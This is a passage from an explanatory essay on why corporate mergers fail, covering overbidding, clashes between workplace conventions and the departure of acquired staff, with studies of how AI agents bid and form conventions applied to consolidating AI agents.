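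The executives in this sample would, on average, have made money by exercising their options earlier, which suggests they weren't holding them because they had good private information about the company. Malmendier and Tate got the same results with a different measure, based on whether the business press called an executive "confident" and "optimistic" or used words like "cautious" and "frugal". Investors reacted worse to overconfident executives' bids, but share prices reflect everything about a deal, so these reactions can't show whether the executives paid too much or chose poor targets.

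In Malmendier and Tate's model, overconfidence leads to overpayment only when competition pushes the price above what the target is actually worth to the acquirer. Suppose a target is worth 100 alone and the true synergies are 10, so it is worth 110 to the acquirer. An overconfident executive expects synergies of 30 and would pay up to 130. If the strongest rival stops at 105, the executive wins at about that price and the acquirer's shareholders still gain 5. If the rival stops at 120, they lose 10.

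Overconfident executives sometimes fail to outbid rational ones, although Roll's theory would suggest that they always do. They often believe their own company's shares are worth more than investors think, so they are reluctant to pay with them. If the acquirer is short of cash, this reluctance can make them lose a bidding contest or pass up a merger that would have created value.

### What executives gain from buying

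Some executives may overpay knowingly, because shareholders pay for the target while the executives enjoy many of the benefits of running a larger company. In *The Merger Mystery*, Meeks and Meeks (2022) ask why companies now make some 40,000 acquisitions a year worldwide, up from about a thousand four decades earlier, even though the results have so often been disappointing. They doubt that optimism alone could explain why capable executives with highly trained advisers keep repeating the mistake. They attribute it in large part to how well acquisitions pay the people who arrange them.

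Chief executives of larger companies earn more, regardless of performance, and buying another company is the fastest way to grow. London Stock Exchange Group's $27 billion purchase of the data company Refinitiv in 2021 tripled its revenue in a month. The group raised its chief executive's base salary by 25% to reflect its new size, and its shares fell 25% in the same month. Vodafone gave its chief executive a $10 million award for completing the $181 billion purchase of Mannesmann in 2000. Six years later, Vodafone wrote off about $43 billion of goodwill, mostly from that purchase.

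Linking pay to performance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The consumer-goods company Reckitt Benckiser gave its chief executive shares based on growth in earnings per share. The *Financial Times* reported that buying Mead Johnson with borrowed money would increase that growth enough to earn him about $15–17 million. A debt-financed purchase raises earnings per share when the target earns more than the interest on the debt, even if neither business performs any better.

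Larger companies are also harder to take over, which protects their executives' jobs. According to one journalist whom Meeks and Meeks cite, Bayer paid $63 billion for Monsanto in 2018 because the deal was expected to make Bayer invulnerable to a takeover. Bayer's shares fell by more than 40% in the following year.

Meeks and Meeks chose to focus on failures, so their cases can't show how often executives' private interests decide a deal. They also cite a broader finding by Harford and Li that the acquirer's chief executive came out ahead in three-quarters of the mergers that left its shareholders worse off. But an overconfident executive who expected the merger to succeed would receive the same pay rise, so this figure doesn't show anyone's motive.

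The best remedy depends on why executives overpay. Paying them in shares gives self-interested executives a reason not to, but as Malmendier and Tate point out, overconfident executives already believe they are serving shareholders. Independent directors may be more useful against overconfidence. Self-interest can also lower the price when the target's executives are the ones who gain. Meeks and Meeks cite a study in which those who did especially well out of a sale tended to accept smaller premiums for their shareholders.

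### Winners and losers of the same contest

Takeover battles provide the closest thing to an experiment on the cost of winning. In *Winning by Losing*, Malmendier, Moretti and Peters (2012) compared companies that won a contested target with companies that bid for the same target and lost. Their American sample included 112 contests between 1985 and 2012. They focused on the longer half, which lasted from six months to over two years, because a long contest suggests that either side could have won.

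The losers' shares show how the winners' might have performed without the merger. Both companies wanted the same target, so they were probably alike in ways an ordinary benchmark would miss. For example, a company whose shares had risen sharply before the contest usually faced a rival whose shares had risen too. Winners and losers also had similar profitability, debt and market valuations. Their share returns moved closely together for three years before the contest, as did analysts' forecasts of their earnings.

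The returns diverged after the mergers, and three years later the winners' returns, measured from just before the contest, trailed the losers' by 24 percentage points. The gap was 35 points in the contests that newspaper reports confirmed and 14 points in an international sample. Winning appeared to hurt the acquirer's shareholders in 66% of the American contests. Investors didn't foresee this, since the winners' announcement returns didn't predict their later performance relative to the losers.

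Much of the gap comes from losers doing well rather than winners doing badly, so the result depends on whether the winners would have done equally well if they had lost. The losers might have benefited from the merger, for instance if the merged company raised its prices and lost customers to them. Malmendier and colleagues reply that companies wouldn't fight so long for a merger that helped their rivals more than themselves, but this is less convincing if executives sometimes fight for their own benefit.

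The evidence that overpayment caused the gap is mixed. Winners' and losers' operating cash flows stayed close together after the merger, as one would expect if the businesses ran normally and the buyer had paid too much. But the premiums were too small to explain the whole loss. They averaged 63% of the target's market value but only 10% of the acquirer's, because the acquirers were much larger. An acquirer that got nothing for its premium would lose about 10% of its value, less than half of the 24-point gap. Overpayment could account for the rest only if the targets were worth less than their market price before the bids.

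Contests with more bidders or higher premiums didn't have significantly worse outcomes either, though the test for the number of bidders was weak because 80 of the 112 contests had only two. Debt may be part of the explanation, since winners' net debt rose from 12% to 20% of their market value while losers' stayed about the same. The gap in outcomes between winners and losers was 56 points for all-cash deals and 20 points for deals paid at least partly in shares, but that difference could be due to chance.

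The result may also be out of date. Winners trailed losers by 55 points in contests before 2000 but were 14 points ahead in later ones, a lead small enough to be chance. Malmendier and colleagues link the change to the decline of hostile bids, which had by far the worst results but were rare even in their sample.

### AI agents as bidders

Economists have begun to test language models in the auctions they use to study people. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) included auctions in which an item was worth the same amount to everyone, between $20 and $29. The bidders in each auction were copies of one model, told to maximise expected profit. Each saw a different estimate of the item's value, which could be wrong by up to $20 in either direction.

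GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, showed a clear winner's curse. When winners paid their own bids, they lost an average of $2.54 with four bidders and $5.55 with seven, and no winner made a profit with seven. By the formula above, a model that bid the figure it saw would have lost about $12 with four bidders and $15 with seven, so GPT-4o lowered its bids, but not by enough. When winners paid the second-highest bid, they made $1.30 on average with four bidders, roughly broke even with five, and lost about $2.80 with six or seven.

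GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from August 2025, bid almost perfectly in sealed auctions where it knew what the item was worth to it. When it had to estimate a value that was the same for all bidders, its results differed from the theoretical benchmark by 30% if winners paid their own bids and by 15% if they paid the second-highest. Shah and colleagues put the equivalent figures for people at roughly 48% and 18%, based on older experiments. GPT-5-mini's common-value figures come from only 30 auctions, and newer models may do better. But bidding well when the value is known evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will allow for the possibility that it won because its estimate was too high.

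AI bidders therefore face the same statistical problem as human ones. A capable agent could calculate the correction, but it would first have to recognise the situation and estimate how many rivals it faced and how uncertain their figures were. Bidders that shared one goal could avoid the problem by averaging their estimates, since independent errors tend to cancel out. The winner's curse depends on a conflict of interest, which gives rivals good reason to keep their estimates to themselves.

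However, copies of one model may not make independent errors. Several bidders in a takeover might use the same model to read the same accounts, and it might overvalue the target in the same way for all of them. If five copies all estimate 115 for a target worth 100, the winner is no more optimistic than the losers and the number of bidders no longer matters, but the price still reaches about 115. Each bidder might even take the others' bids as confirmation of its own estimate. A single buyer who asked ten copies for a valuation would have a similar problem, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between copies.

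Hubris in Roll's sense is a human friction because it comes from pride. But an agent that bids only when its estimate exceeds the market price will overestimate in the same way without any pride, unless it corrects for that bias. Renneboog and Vansteenkiste mention bidders' slanted press releases as one reason people may overestimate synergies, and an agent trained on those releases might overestimate them too. The acquirer could check whether the agent is too optimistic by having it forecast the results of many past deals whose outcomes it has not seen.

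Current evidence doesn't suggest that language models share people's general tendency to bid too high. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid and each bidder knows the item's value to itself, the best strategy is to bid exactly that value. In one experiment with such auctions, about 92% of people's mistakes were overbids. Among bids that missed the value by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's were too low, but Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly overbid.

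An AI agent has no salary to raise or job to protect, but if its developers rewarded it for completing deals, it would have the same reason to overpay as an executive whose pay rises with the size of the company. Changing only the wording of a prompt can also change how much an agent bids. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports a March experiment in which two language-model bidders competed for 300 rounds. With one prompt, they often bid well below the item's value and made an average profit of 11.5% of that value, while with another they bid close to the full value and made 0.6%. A perfectly obedient agent would also overpay if a chief executive who wanted a bigger company told it to.

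### Consolidation without a purchase price

A company that consolidates its own agents has no seller to overpay, and charging its departments for the computing power it moves between agents doesn't change its total wealth. But if it has to buy another developer or license an outside model, it can overpay like any other buyer.

The selection error behind the winner's curse can cause a loss even when there is no seller. Suppose a company tests five equally good agents, and each score can be wrong by up to 20 points in either direction. On average, the top scorer will look 13.3 points better than it really is. If moving all the work to that agent costs as much as a 10-point improvement is worth, the company will expect a gain but lose the equivalent of 10 points. Testing the top scorer again on new tasks before the move would give the company an unbiased estimate.

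## Culture clash and incompatible conventions

An acquirer can pay a fair price and still lose money because the two workforces don't work well together. Business writers often blame culture, but they use the word for two things. One is loyalties and values, such as pride in the old company or a belief that service matters more than speed. The other is shared conventions, which let people act together without explaining everything.

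Two teams can misunderstand each other even when they have the same values and no resentment. Suppose both teams put customers first, but one marks a request "urgent" if it is due this week and the other only if a customer's system has failed. After a merger, real emergencies would wait in a queue of routine requests.

### Culture as shared knowledge

The economist Jacques Crémer defined culture in 1993 as knowledge shared by a large part of a firm's employees but not by the population they come from. *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (Weber and Camerer, 2003) uses a similar definition. On this view, culture saves time. In one of Crémer's examples, sailors say "sheet" because it is quicker than describing the rope that flattens the sail, and the word works as long as everyone on board knows it.

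The economist Kenneth Arrow had earlier called such conventions "codes". He pointed out that a code depends on the history of the group that developed it, so two firms can have very different codes that are equally efficient. An acquirer that inspected each firm separately might find nothing wrong, because the problems appear only when people from both firms work on the same task.

The two kinds of culture can overlap in a single term. After AOL merged with Time Warner, some Time Warner employees called their new colleagues "Assholes Online" (Camerer and Weber, 2003, *Organizational codes in the lab*). A newcomer could quickly learn what the nickname meant without sharing the contempt behind it.

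### A merger in the laboratory

Weber and Camerer tested whether incompatible codes alone could damage a merger. They gave every student the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, the experimenter marked eight pictures for a "manager", who described them so that a partner, the "employee", could pick them out in the right order. Each earned a dollar, less a third of a cent for every second the pair took.

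Each pair played 20 rounds and swapped roles after every round. The managers' descriptions were long at first but soon got shorter. One pair began by describing three people, their clothes and the charts on two computer screens, and ended up saying "PowerPoint". Another pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because a man in it looked like Uday Rao, a professor who taught them both. The average time per round fell from 249 seconds in the first to 48 in the twentieth.

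The experimenters then merged two pairs, choosing one at random as the acquirer. One member of the acquiring pair became the manager. For ten more rounds, the manager described the pictures to two employees at once, the manager's old partner and a member of the other pair. The fourth student took no further part. The manager earned the average of what the two employees earned, so nobody gained by insisting on their own pair's words.

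| Stage | Average time per round (seconds) |
|---|---|
| First round of the experiment | 249 |
| Last rounds before the merger | 52 |
| First round after the merger | 130 |
| Rounds 1–5 after the merger | 111 |
| Rounds 6–10 after the merger | 61 |

In all 11 sessions the merged group was slower in its first five rounds than the pairs had been in their last five. The manager's old partner slowed down too, because both employees had to listen to the longer explanations. In the first merged round the old partner took 114 seconds and the new employee took 146, but by the fourth round each took about 80. Groups that started with two employees learned just as fast as the pairs, so directing two people wasn't in itself the problem.

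Despite these figures, the merger may still have been a good idea. The merged group did the same work with three people instead of four, so it would break even on wages at about 69 seconds a round, and it beat that from the sixth round. If it had stayed at 61 seconds, it would have needed roughly 20 more rounds after the experiment ended to make up for its slow start. The merger would therefore look like a failure if a company judged it after ten rounds, but a modest success after 40.

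Before the merger, the students forecast the merged group's average time over its ten rounds. They had seen both pairs' full records, and whoever dropped out would win $10 for a forecast within three seconds of the true average or $4 for one within 20. Their average forecast was 69 seconds, and the true average was 86. Of 43 forecasts, 33 were too optimistic. The merger needed an average of 69 seconds to break even within the ten rounds, so the average student in effect expected it to break even.

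The students also tended to blame one another. In one session the manager kept asking for the picture with "coffee mugs", which the new employee knew as "cupboard in back". She found a likely picture and asked whether it had a cupboard. It did, but the annoyed manager told her to just look for the mugs. On a nine-point scale of competence, new employees rated their old partner 6.7 on average and their new manager 4.8. The managers' old partners rated the manager 7.3 and the new employee 6.2, even though they recognised that the new employee had the harder job.

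Some of those low ratings may have been fair because the new partner was slow. But the acquiring pair was picked at random, so the acquired employees had no reason to expect a worse manager than the partner they had lost. Weber and Camerer suggest that such misplaced blame may help explain why so many people leave after real mergers.

In *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments*, Feiler and Camerer (2010) had participants develop a code for a set of pictures, then bid for the extra payment they would need to join a merged group. The two lowest bidders joined. On average, participants judged the cost of merging fairly accurately, but those who joined were too optimistic, because the people who expected the least trouble asked for the least money. Feiler and Camerer call this an "organizational winner's curse", and the same selection effect could lead a company to underestimate the cost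 of a culture clash.

### Evidence from real mergers

Employees of a real company share far more than a code for 16 pictures. Weber and Camerer argue that larger differences should cause more trouble, which is plausible, but real companies also have more time to adjust and can hire people to help. Their experiment shows that incompatible codes can slow a merged group down, but it can't show what share of corporate merger failures they explain.

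Two kinds of field study have linked cultural similarity to better merger results, but both measure similarity after the outcome is known. In one, researchers ask employees of merged companies how similar the two firms used to be. The employees who answer are the ones who stayed, and people in a successful merger may remember the two firms as more alike than they were. In the other, researchers score published case studies for similarity and success, already knowing how each merger ended.

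Stahl and Voigt's 2008 meta-analysis of this research, *Do Cultural Differences Matter in Mergers and Acquisitions?*, offers only "a tentative model", according to its subtitle. The studies they cite measure cultural difference in several ways, including by nationality and by management style, and outcomes in this literature range from share returns to executive departures, so one overall answer would be hard to interpret even if all the studies were sound. Cultural difference could also make integration harder while increasing the possible synergies, because a target that works just like the acquirer is easy to absorb but has little to teach it.

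Daimler-Benz's 1998 merger with Chrysler is a standard example of culture clash. Both companies were doing well, and Chrysler was the most profitable American carmaker. Within months the merged company's share price had fallen by about half from its peak, and Chrysler soon began to lose money. Weber and Camerer, relying on a book by Vlasic and Stertz, largely blame cultural differences. Daimler's managers were formal and structured, while Chrysler's were relaxed, and the two sides disagreed about pay scales and travel expenses.

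The same facts fit other explanations. A dispute about pay scales is partly about money, and the two sides may have understood each other well. Daimler had promised a "merger of equals" and then came to dominate, which would anger people from any culture. Chrysler's profits might also have fallen without a merger, because exceptionally good years often don't last. None of this rules out a clash of conventions, but a single case isn't enough to distinguish it from wounded pride, a struggle for control or a downturn.

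### How AI agents form conventions

A merger of AI agents might avoid human frictions such as blame and loyalty to an old employer, although language models learn from human writing and may reproduce its habits. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) examines stakes, observed norms and reputation as reasons for favouritism among agents. Incompatible codes are more likely to remain. Everyone in Weber and Camerer's merged groups wanted to finish quickly, so the time they lost to misunderstanding came from a general coordination problem.

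Groups of language models can develop conventions on their own. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports an experiment in which groups of 24 copies of one model played a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen copies each picked a letter from a list of ten, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its own last five turns, but the instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by the fifteenth round.

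Separate groups of the same model didn't always settle on the same letter, although some letters won more often than others. So two sets of copies can end up with incompatible conventions because their histories differ, as Arrow argued for firms. A strong built-in preference leads groups to the same convention. When the list contained the whole alphabet, every group chose "A", because almost every copy preferred it from the start.

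Critics have argued that the models could have produced such results because their training data described naming games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that groups developed preferences even when the individual copies had none. For a merger, where the skill came from matters less than the fact that separate groups ended up with different letters.

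Groups of agents don't always settle on a single convention. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), the typical group was down to three or fewer conventions after about 200 rounds, but only a minority reached a single one in the early phase of the simulation. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, took 14 to 24 times longer than others to reach agreement and failed to do so in one run out of three. A company that takes over a group of agents may find them using several different conventions.

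### When two conventions meet

Nobody appears to have repeated Weber and Camerer's merger experiment with two groups of AI agents that have settled on different codes. Flint Ashery and colleagues came close by letting a group settle on one name and then adding agents that always used another. The smallest share of newcomers that could convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker of two names without any newcomers.

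Below the necessary share, the group kept using both names. Those newcomers never changed their behaviour, whereas agents in a real consolidation might adapt to each other. The experiment best matches a consolidation in which a company fixes one side's terms in its instructions and leaves the other side to adjust. Even then, the agents may settle on the name that suits the model's tendencies, regardless of which side is larger or which name is more useful.

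The result also depends on who talks to whom. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated groups of 10,000 agents using response patterns taken from four older models. In networks where a few agents had many more contacts than the rest, a median of 3% of the group could overturn a convention if they held the best-connected positions. It took 16% in random positions and 35% in the least connected ones. Agreement also took up to 12 times longer in sparse networks.

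A company that controls both sets of agents could use this by changing the controller's vocabulary first, since every other agent deals with it. A faulty or hostile controller could spread a bad convention quickly in the same way. If the company keeps the two sets mostly separate after joining them, it should expect them to keep their own codes for longer.

An experiment with mixed groups of people and AI agents suggests what can happen when different habits meet. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of agents in a game where players had to agree on descriptions (*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*). A few agents helped people reach a convention of their own, while a large share of agents produced strong agreement on the agents' convention. Groups with intermediate shares had trouble agreeing. Two evenly matched groups of AI agents may have trouble too, but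 part of the difficulty in this game came from people at first resisting terms from partners they believed to be AI.

### Copies of one model and different models

Copies of one model start with similar habits, which helps them coordinate even without a shared history. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, without communicating, models from the same family match each other's choices much better than mixed models do, because their answers vary less. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a larger gap in a game called Stag Hunt, where players do best if they all choose the risky option but lose out if they choose it alone. Without messages, a group of agents from four model families never cooperated, while agents grouped by family cooperated 52.2% of the time. One-word messages greatly increased cooperation in the mixed group, which means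 much of the gap came from the lack of communication.

Copies may also avoid a clash by never developing a private code. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, gave pairs of GPT-5 agents a picture task like Weber and Camerer's, using abstract shapes. Human pairs playing a similar game cut their descriptions to about 30% of the original length by the later rounds. The agents' descriptions stayed at around 90%, and their turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people.

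Wang and colleagues tested whether the agents' words depended on a particular partner by matching rounds about the same shape from different conversations. Agents that had never talked to each other shared expressions in 98.2% of turns, about the same as the 97.9% for real partners. Among people, real partners shared expressions in roughly one turn in five, and strangers rarely did. Two of these GPT-5 pairs could probably merge with little disruption because they had no private code to reconcile, but their long descriptions added work in every round.

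The test covered only one model, and the agents' games were so short that each shape came up less than twice on average. The rules also didn't reward short messages. A company that pays for every token would want its agents to be brief, and developers can train them to be. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes models that learned to shorten their messages through simulated games with each other. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), further training on human conversations had a similar effect.

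Such training would recreate the problem that Weber and Camerer's students had. The more a group shortens its messages with a private code, the more it has to explain when outsiders join. Longer messages make a later merger easier, so a company that expects to reorganise its agents often may prefer to keep the messages long.

### Learning a code or receiving it

An agent can learn a convention by watching others or by being told the rule. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. It placed a newcomer in a simulated setting, such as a café or a shop, where the other agents followed an arbitrary hidden rule about, say, which door to use. Any agent that broke the rule got a visible red mark. After 200 steps of practice, the newcomer had to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

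Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, succeeded 55.3% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0%. When the experimenters told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%. More practice would probably not have closed the gap, because the stronger models' understanding of the rule improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then mostly levelled off.

The models learned mainly from their own penalties and little from what happened to others. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a wrong theory while other agents made 173 unpenalized moves that contradicted it, and dropped it only after being penalized itself. People doing the same task said they relied mostly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally. An agent that joins another company's system might therefore have to learn the conventions there by making its own mistakes, some of which would affect real customers.

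Agents can also pick up habits that serve no purpose. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer agent answered exam questions alongside a group that shared its reasoning only with those who followed a hidden style rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". The newcomer could not learn the rule from a record of the last ten discussions, even when it ran on a leading model. Adding a separate step that worked out the rule and edited the newcomer's answers helped a good deal. But when the group also had meaningless habits, the newcomer copied those too, and kept doing so even when the experimenters penalised the copying. An agent that learns a target's conventions from old transcripts could preserve habits the target never needed.

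Somebody who knows the rule can quickly tell it to an agent. A list of 16 picture names would probably have spared Weber and Camerer's students much of their trouble, and a couple of them asked for a few minutes to talk before the merged rounds. A real company has far more conventions, and its employees may not notice most of them until an outsider gets confused. AI agents have an advantage because a company can log all their messages. It could search the logs for private terms and build a glossary before it joins two groups. It would then need to check the glossary with agents from the original group, because models easily mistake a habit for a rule.

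The company also has to decide whose code to keep. Camerer and Weber found that groups earned more when one founder made up all the names than when members took turns, possibly because one person's names are more coherent and easier to remember. But the groups with a single founder were less satisfied and contributed less to a common fund in a later game. Agents without such feelings could use one founder's code without these drawbacks. In a second experiment, groups with very consistent codes did worse when they met new kinds of pictures, and AI agents might too.

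## Departing staff and lost knowledge

A glossary can preserve some of what a target company's employees know, but they never write most of it down. An acquirer can own patents, machines and software, but not employees, who may resign soon after the deal closes and take their knowledge to another employer. The acquirer then loses that knowledge, even if the purchase price included it.

When one person leaves, a company can lose more than that person's knowledge. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, cites studies in which a founding team or a group of inventors lost a single member and the rest did much worse in the long run. Buying a whole company keeps such teams together, and the acquirer doesn't have to work out who deserves the credit for their results. But an acquirer that doesn't know who matters most also doesn't know whom to persuade to stay. *Turnover During a Corporate Merger*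 (2021) points out that merging companies lose departing employees' knowledge just when they need it for integration.

Merged companies can apparently replace many employees without much loss, though this may not be true when the acquirer buys a business mainly for its staff. *Post Merger Restructuring of the Labor Force* (2026) reports that employees left merged companies at twice the rate at which jobs disappeared, yet output per worker rose. Many jobs moved from the target to the acquirer, but few employees moved with them, and acquirers filled most of those jobs with outsiders. Acquirers did transfer managers between the two companies to spread operational knowledge.

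### Acquired workers and ordinary hires

New employees often leave, so a high departure rate after an acquisition might be normal. Kim therefore compared workers from acquired startups with people the same acquirer hired in the usual way in the same year. Kim used American census data on 3,700 acquisitions of high-tech companies less than ten years old, made between 1990 and 2011. The comparison included about 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million ordinary hires, matched on earnings, age and gender. Kim left out founders and the earliest employees, who might have had a say in the sale.

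In the January 2020 draft, 34% of acquired workers left in the first year after the acquisition, compared with 12% of ordinary hires. Somers gives 33% and 12% in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, from another draft with a slightly different sample. The table shows how the gap changed in the matched groups. Its last column is the departure rate of ordinary hires plus Kim's estimate of the gap.

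| Years after the acquisition | Ordinary hires who had left | Gap (percentage points) | Acquired workers who had left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 21.7 | 32.5% |
| 2 | 35.0% | 13.6 | 48.6% |
| 3 | 51.7% | 9.0 | 60.7% |

The gap narrowed because ordinary hires kept leaving. Of the ordinary hires who stayed beyond the first year, about 46% left in the next two years, compared with about 42% of the acquired workers who stayed that long. An acquisition seems to cause a burst of early departures, after which the remaining staff are about as likely to stay as ordinary hires. These figures understate the target's losses because Kim excluded the roughly 10% of acquired workers who didn't stay with the acquirer for even two quarters.

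The census data don't distinguish resignations from dismissals, so the acquirers may have fired some of these people. Kim gives two reasons to think most of them resigned. Acquired workers who left weren't much more likely to become unemployed than other leavers. An acquirer that wanted only the technology would also have dismissed more people from targets that held patents, but those targets lost staff at about the same rate as others. Neither reason is conclusive, because skilled engineers find new jobs quickly and an acquirer may keep them for six months just to hand over their work.

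Kim thinks acquired workers leave because they didn't choose their new employer. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he described an online fashion startup whose employees learn that Walmart has bought it and that they must move to Arkansas. They might have stayed if Amazon had been the buyer. Acquirers usually offer stock options that employees earn over three or four years, but many people leave anyway.

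To test this explanation, Kim rated a company as more entrepreneurial if more of its former employees had moved to startups instead of established companies. He called a worker mismatched if their old employer scored higher than the acquirer, which was true of just over half of both acquired workers and ordinary hires. Mismatch raised acquired workers' first-year departure rate by 8.1 percentage points but barely affected that of ordinary hires, who presumably knew what they were choosing.

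That supports Kim's explanation but leaves much of the gap unexplained. Acquired workers without a mismatch were still 16.9 percentage points more likely than ordinary hires to leave in the first year. Since 56% of acquired workers had a mismatch, mismatches account for only about a fifth of the first-year gap and about half of the third-year gap. The rest may come from dismissals or from other changes that workers didn't choose, such as a new manager or city.

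Kim also said in the interview that the effect was stronger for the very best employees, but his figures support a narrower claim. Among ordinary hires, people in the top quarter of the acquirer's pay range were less likely to leave. From the second year on, high pay made less difference among acquired workers, possibly because they had waited a year for their first shares. Acquired high earners still left slightly less often than other acquired workers.

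*Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022) provides better evidence about key staff. It used more than 30 million résumés to study acquisitions of venture-backed companies. It also found much higher turnover among acquired employees than among hired ones, and the gap grew with rank and education. Departures were most common in critical executive, technical, business development and sales jobs.

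The published version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), keeps the main finding but focuses more on what makes people stay. The gap was smaller for workers who had been with the target longer, for teams whose founders remained, and for targets that the acquirer kept as separate units. However, a separate unit that keeps working as before gives the acquirer fewer synergies.

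Practice may also help. In the 2020 draft, companies that bought several startups got no better at avoiding a mismatch, but they lost fewer staff when one occurred. Mismatch raised a target's departure rate over three years by 3.7 percentage points, and each startup the acquirer had bought before reduced that increase by about 0.9 points. If each earlier deal had the same effect, about four would cancel the increase.

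### Leavers who start competitors

The harm a departure does depends partly on where the person goes. *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (Kim, 2022) found that acquisitions substantially increased the rate at which a startup's employees founded their own companies, inside and outside its industry. Most of the increase came from highly skilled people. The increase was larger when the acquirer moved the startup to its own location, and mostly disappeared when the startup stayed where it was. Kim suggests that employees may leave to pursue ideas the new owner neglects.

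An earlier working paper, *Hiring through Startup Acquisitions*, reports that many of these new companies appeared to compete with the acquirer and hurt its long-run performance. The drug maker Eli Lilly had this problem after it bought Hybritech in the 1980s to enter the diagnostic test market. *Who leaves or stays after a start-up is acquired?* (Ballard, 2024) quotes Kim's account that most of Hybritech's senior managers soon left and that former employees launched Amylin, IDEC and Nanogen.

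### Executive turnover after takeovers

After a merger, the acquired company's executives leave at high rates for much longer than a year or two. *Recent Research*, in strategy+business, describes a 2008 study in which Krug and Shill followed more than 23,000 executives at over 1,000 companies for 17 years. More than 30% of an acquired company's executives left in the first year and about 20% in the second. Over ten years, an average of 21% left each year, more than twice the rate at companies that hadn't merged. When a company was acquired several times, nearly half its executives left in the first year.

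If 21% of executives left each year, fewer than one in ten of the original group would remain after ten years, compared with about a third at half that rate. *Executive Turnover in Acquired Firms* (Krug, 2003) had already found unusually high rates of quitting up to nine years after a takeover. Many of those who quit that late had probably joined after the deal, so resentment of the takeover can't fully explain the departures.

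Krug notes in VCU News (2008) that the loss of top executives goes together with poor company performance. Either could cause the other, since a struggling company may dismiss its executives and some acquirers buy a company to replace them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Keeping the Right People* reports Bergh's study of 104 acquisitions, which found that acquirers were more likely to keep a company over five years if they retained its longest-serving executives. Bergh attributes this to the executives' particular knowledge of the organisation. But acquirers may also find it easier to retain experienced executives when the business is already doing well.

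### Who should control local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody could plan a whole economy centrally, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who can't pass it all on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig apply his argument to companies. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café franchiser and the managers of two cafés. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one. All three decide how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they bargain over the profit, and anyone who owns a café can fall back on it if the bargaining fails.

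The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters can direct both cafés together instead of only hers. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's value, from 0 to 1, that she could achieve with her café but without headquarters.

The model divides the profit by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join the business. Three parties can join in six orders. A manager joins last in two of them, and her contribution is then the same whoever owns the cafés. In one order she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining three she joins before headquarters, so only what she can do alone counts. If v is the value of her extra effort when she works with headquarters and one café, the part of her incentive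 that depends on ownership is:

Central ownership: λv/6

Local ownership: v/6 + αv/2

Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so meeting this condition is enough to make central ownership better, though it can sometimes be better even when λ is lower. If a manager can achieve half as much alone (α = 0.5), the condition requires coordination to multiply the value of her effort by more than 2.5. If she can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough.

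So far, we have assumed that headquarters can use a café without the manager who knows its customers. If we instead assume that the café is useless without her knowledge and that she can't pass it on, owning the other café no longer helps headquarters when it bargains with one manager, because the other manager's knowledge is missing. Central ownership then removes each manager's fallback and has no benefit, so local ownership is always better. Kim's finding that separate units keep more of their staff fits this result, although his explanation is about workers' preferences, not their bargaining power.

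Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make more of this knowledge transferable. AI can make old paper records searchable, learn an expert's habits from transcripts and other traces of work, and find patterns that no person could list. Walmart's headquarters can now use sales data to learn about surplus stock, which Hayek thought a local shopkeeper would know best. Once headquarters can obtain local knowledge, the 1 + 3α condition applies again. Headquarters can also share its own knowledge with local managers, which may help them work independently, but strong gains from coordination would still favour centralisation.

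Headquarters also needs the capacity to use what it receives. If there are N managers and headquarters can process information about only K of their cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.5, λ must exceed about 3.0 if headquarters can handle half the cafés, but only about 1.5 if it can handle them all.

Some conditions still favour local control. People may remain better at reading a customer's face or handling rare cases with little data. Even if AI made every decision, a local agent could respond faster than a distant controller and keep working if the connection failed. A rover on Mars, for example, can't wait several minutes for instructions from Earth. Privacy law may prevent a company from pooling its data, and many people want a human judge or doctor to make certain decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to become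 a smaller part of the economy, though they think local decisions may keep an advantage in turbulent periods.

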